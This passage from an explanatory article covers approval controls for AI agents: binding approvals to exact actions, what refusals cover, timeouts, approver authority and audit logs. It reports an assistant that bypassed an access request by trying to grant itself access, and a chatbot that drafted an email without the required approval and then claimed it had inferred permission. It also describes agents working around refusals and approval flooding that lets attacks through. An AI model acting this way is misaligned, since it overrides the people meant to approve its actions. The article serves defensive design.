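Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two updated their rules from the user's decisions but gave the user no way to prevent or undo the updates. Michael and Roesner point out that this assumes a decision made once applies to all later circumstances.

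They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and most of these were better at letting users change their minds. The exception was Claude Cowork, where users couldn't withdraw access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. Michael and Roesner judged the products from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

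### Tying an approval to one action

An agent can later run a different action from the one a person approved. The remedy is to record the exact action, show the approver that record rather than a paraphrase, and check the action against the record just before it runs.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an article by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes a hypothetical case in which an employee called Emily asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms. The software then records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The receiving system compares the submission with this record and accepts a match only once. A different dashboard or level of access needs a new confirmation, and the authority expires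 if the agent doesn't use it.

Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway on the same principle. It converts each tool call into a standard description of its effect and creates the approval prompt from that description. The user's phone signs a digest, a short code computed from the description, and the gateway then executes only the stored call. In scripted tests, this kept execution within what the user had approved, while approval that was not tied to the stored call did not.

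The same tests also show the method's limits. A simulated approver flooded with requests let attacks through 45% to 60% of the time, because the gateway guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs but doesn't guarantee that anyone read the prompt. Approval also couldn't stop actions that the policy already allowed. Pollishetty and Cargill tested their own design, so independent results would be useful.

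To see what the record has to contain, suppose the user approves an email to the auditor with totals.csv attached. A few minutes later, before sending the email, the agent tries to make the file more useful by adding the individual invoices behind each total. The times and codes below are illustrative.

| Part of the action | Recorded at approval, 10:02 | Found before sending, 10:09 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
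| Tool | Send email | Send email | Yes |
| Recipient | The auditor's address | The same address | Yes |
| Attachment | totals.csv | totals.csv | Yes |
| Digest of the attachment | 7c1e | b940 | No |
| Expiry | 10:17 | Not yet reached | Yes |

A gate that compared only the tool, recipient and file name would send the raw rows under an approval for totals, because only the digest differs. If the gate also compares digests, it can hold the email and show the user the new contents. Alternatively, it could keep a copy of the file from 10:02 and send that. Storing the tool call alone may not be enough, because the call might contain only the file's name.

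The record should also identify the recipient precisely. If it contains only "the auditor" and the software looks up the address when it sends the email, a change to the contacts list between approval and sending would redirect the approved message. Vuppala's workflow uses system identifiers, which stay accurate even if a display name changes.

An expiry time limits how much circumstances can change while a decision is in force. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends reusing an approval only while the conditions behind it still hold. For instance, the auditor's engagement might end before the agent uses an approval to email her.

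A single-use approval creates a problem if the connection fails after the agent sends the email, because the agent can't tell whether the auditor received it. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that withdrawing the approval blocks a retry but leaves the outcome of the original request unresolved.

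An approver may also want to correct a request rather than refuse it. *Tool Approval* describes how this works in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. A reviewer can change the arguments of a call but not switch to a different tool. When Inspect runs the tool itself, it uses the approved arguments, and it doesn't run the call if it can't reproduce them exactly. In the invoice case, a reviewer could replace report.csv with totals.csv, which would also make the cover note true. The agent would need to learn of the change, though, or it might later tell the user that the auditor has the individual invoices. Inspect's built-in prompt for human reviewers has no way to enter an edit, so editing currently requires a custom reviewer.

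### What a refusal rules out

Refusing to let the agent send report.csv doesn't settle what it may do next. It could send totals.csv, which the user allowed from the start. It could also paste the raw rows into an email or put report.csv in a folder that the auditor can open. The last two actions would defeat the purpose of the refusal without repeating the refused call.

Products differ in what a refusal covers. In Snowflake's agent, rejecting a call cancels it and lets the agent try something else. In NemoClaw, a rejected endpoint stays blocked until someone approves it or adds it to the policy, but the agent can still ask for a different endpoint.

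In Codex, a denial by the automated reviewer is meant to cover what the agent was trying to achieve as well as the specific command. OpenAI says the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

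This is the more sensible meaning of "no", but it depends on the agent following an instruction. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists as an open question whether models retry a refused action in another form, and notes that the wording of a refusal can discourage this but can't prevent it. The guide still recommends telling the agent who or what refused and that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" makes retries more likely.

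Users also need a way to refuse the whole aim. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a password file with forbidding anything that requires the password. The gate could enforce the second kind of refusal as a rule. For the invoices, the rule would be that no data copied from individual rows may go to the auditor by any route. A monitor that tracks lineage could apply this rule to a renamed file or a shared folder, but a list of blocked hosts could not.

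An agent may also read a refusal too broadly and abandon a legitimate email because it takes "no" to cover the whole task. *APPA* (2026), a system that controls where information may flow, addresses this by listing permitted next steps with each refusal, such as transforming the data first. The agent, or a person with the authority to decide, can choose one of them or none. Each ruling applies to a single call, and an agent's rulings don't carry over to other agents it starts.

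*AC4A* (2026) leaves the choice to whoever configures the agent. After a denial, the agent can ask the user for permission or suggest a workaround that avoids the forbidden resource. A language model can also work out which permissions the agent needs and wait for the user to confirm them. Another mode sets permissions automatically, but it is suitable only for experiments or where a later audit is enough. Using it for outbound actions would defeat the purpose of asking for approval.

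Codex lets users pick a recent denial by the automated reviewer and approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### When nobody answers

Silence shouldn't count as approval. AWS recommends a time limit for each decision, after which the software notifies another reviewer or falls back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Without a limit, the agent may wait indefinitely. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* similarly denies requests by default if they arrive when no approval screen is available.

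The agent should still be able to tell a refusal from no answer. When Codex's automated reviewer runs out of time, the action doesn't run, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. An agent that confused the two might drop a legitimate task after a timeout or keep asking after a refusal.

### Who may approve

An approval means little if the agent can grant it to itself. While Vuppala's team was testing an assistant that files access requests, a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly. Vuppala therefore has a separate service change permissions, using credentials the agent never sees.

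For high-risk actions, he also wants a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check. Pollishetty and Cargill found no measurable benefit from confirming on a second device instead of through a trusted confirmation on the same machine. Keeping the agent away from the approval screen seems to be what matters, and using a phone is only one way to do that.

A human approver may lack the authority to decide. NVIDIA's instructions require only the OpenShell program and access to the host machine, so anyone who can log in there may be able to open an endpoint. Before granting access, Vuppala's service checks that the approver still has authority over the dashboard and that Emily is still eligible.

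In the invoice case, the user who wrote "summary totals only" can relax that rule. A security operator can judge whether the email provider is safe, but has no authority to change what the user agreed to share. If company policy forbids sending supplier data to outsiders, neither should be able to permit it. Michael and Roesner give a similar example, a customer service agent whose users must not be able to set its permissions just by stating what they want.

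Sometimes the agent approves its own action. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking them. When asked why, Claude claimed it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked.

### What the record should keep

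Current logs record the decision better than the basis for it. According to NVIDIA's *How do I get a real-time audit log of every network request* (2026), NemoClaw logs the host, port, program and outcome. OpenAI says Codex can log whether a call was approved or denied, and whether the user or a setting made the decision. Codex doesn't export these logs by default, and when it does, it removes the text of the user's prompts unless an administrator chooses to keep it.

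AWS asks for a more detailed record, with the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision, and any escalation. It also recommends storing the full context of the decision before notifying the reviewer, but the prompt may have shown the reviewer only part of that context. Vuppala's stricter rule is that the record should state what Emily saw and that her approval should cover only that.

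If the raw invoices leak to the auditor and the log contains only "approved", nobody can tell whether the approver ignored a line about 1,840 raw rows or saw only a file name. The approver might need training in the first case, and the prompt needs redesigning in the second. The software therefore has to save the prompt as it appeared, including which entries were truncated or collapsed and whether the approver opened them. If the contents are sensitive, it can save a description and a digest instead.

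The log also needs a separate entry for what happened after the decision. With agents that run their own tools, Inspect discards every call in a response if a reviewer rejects one of them. A call approved just before the rejected one is therefore logged as approved even though it never ran.
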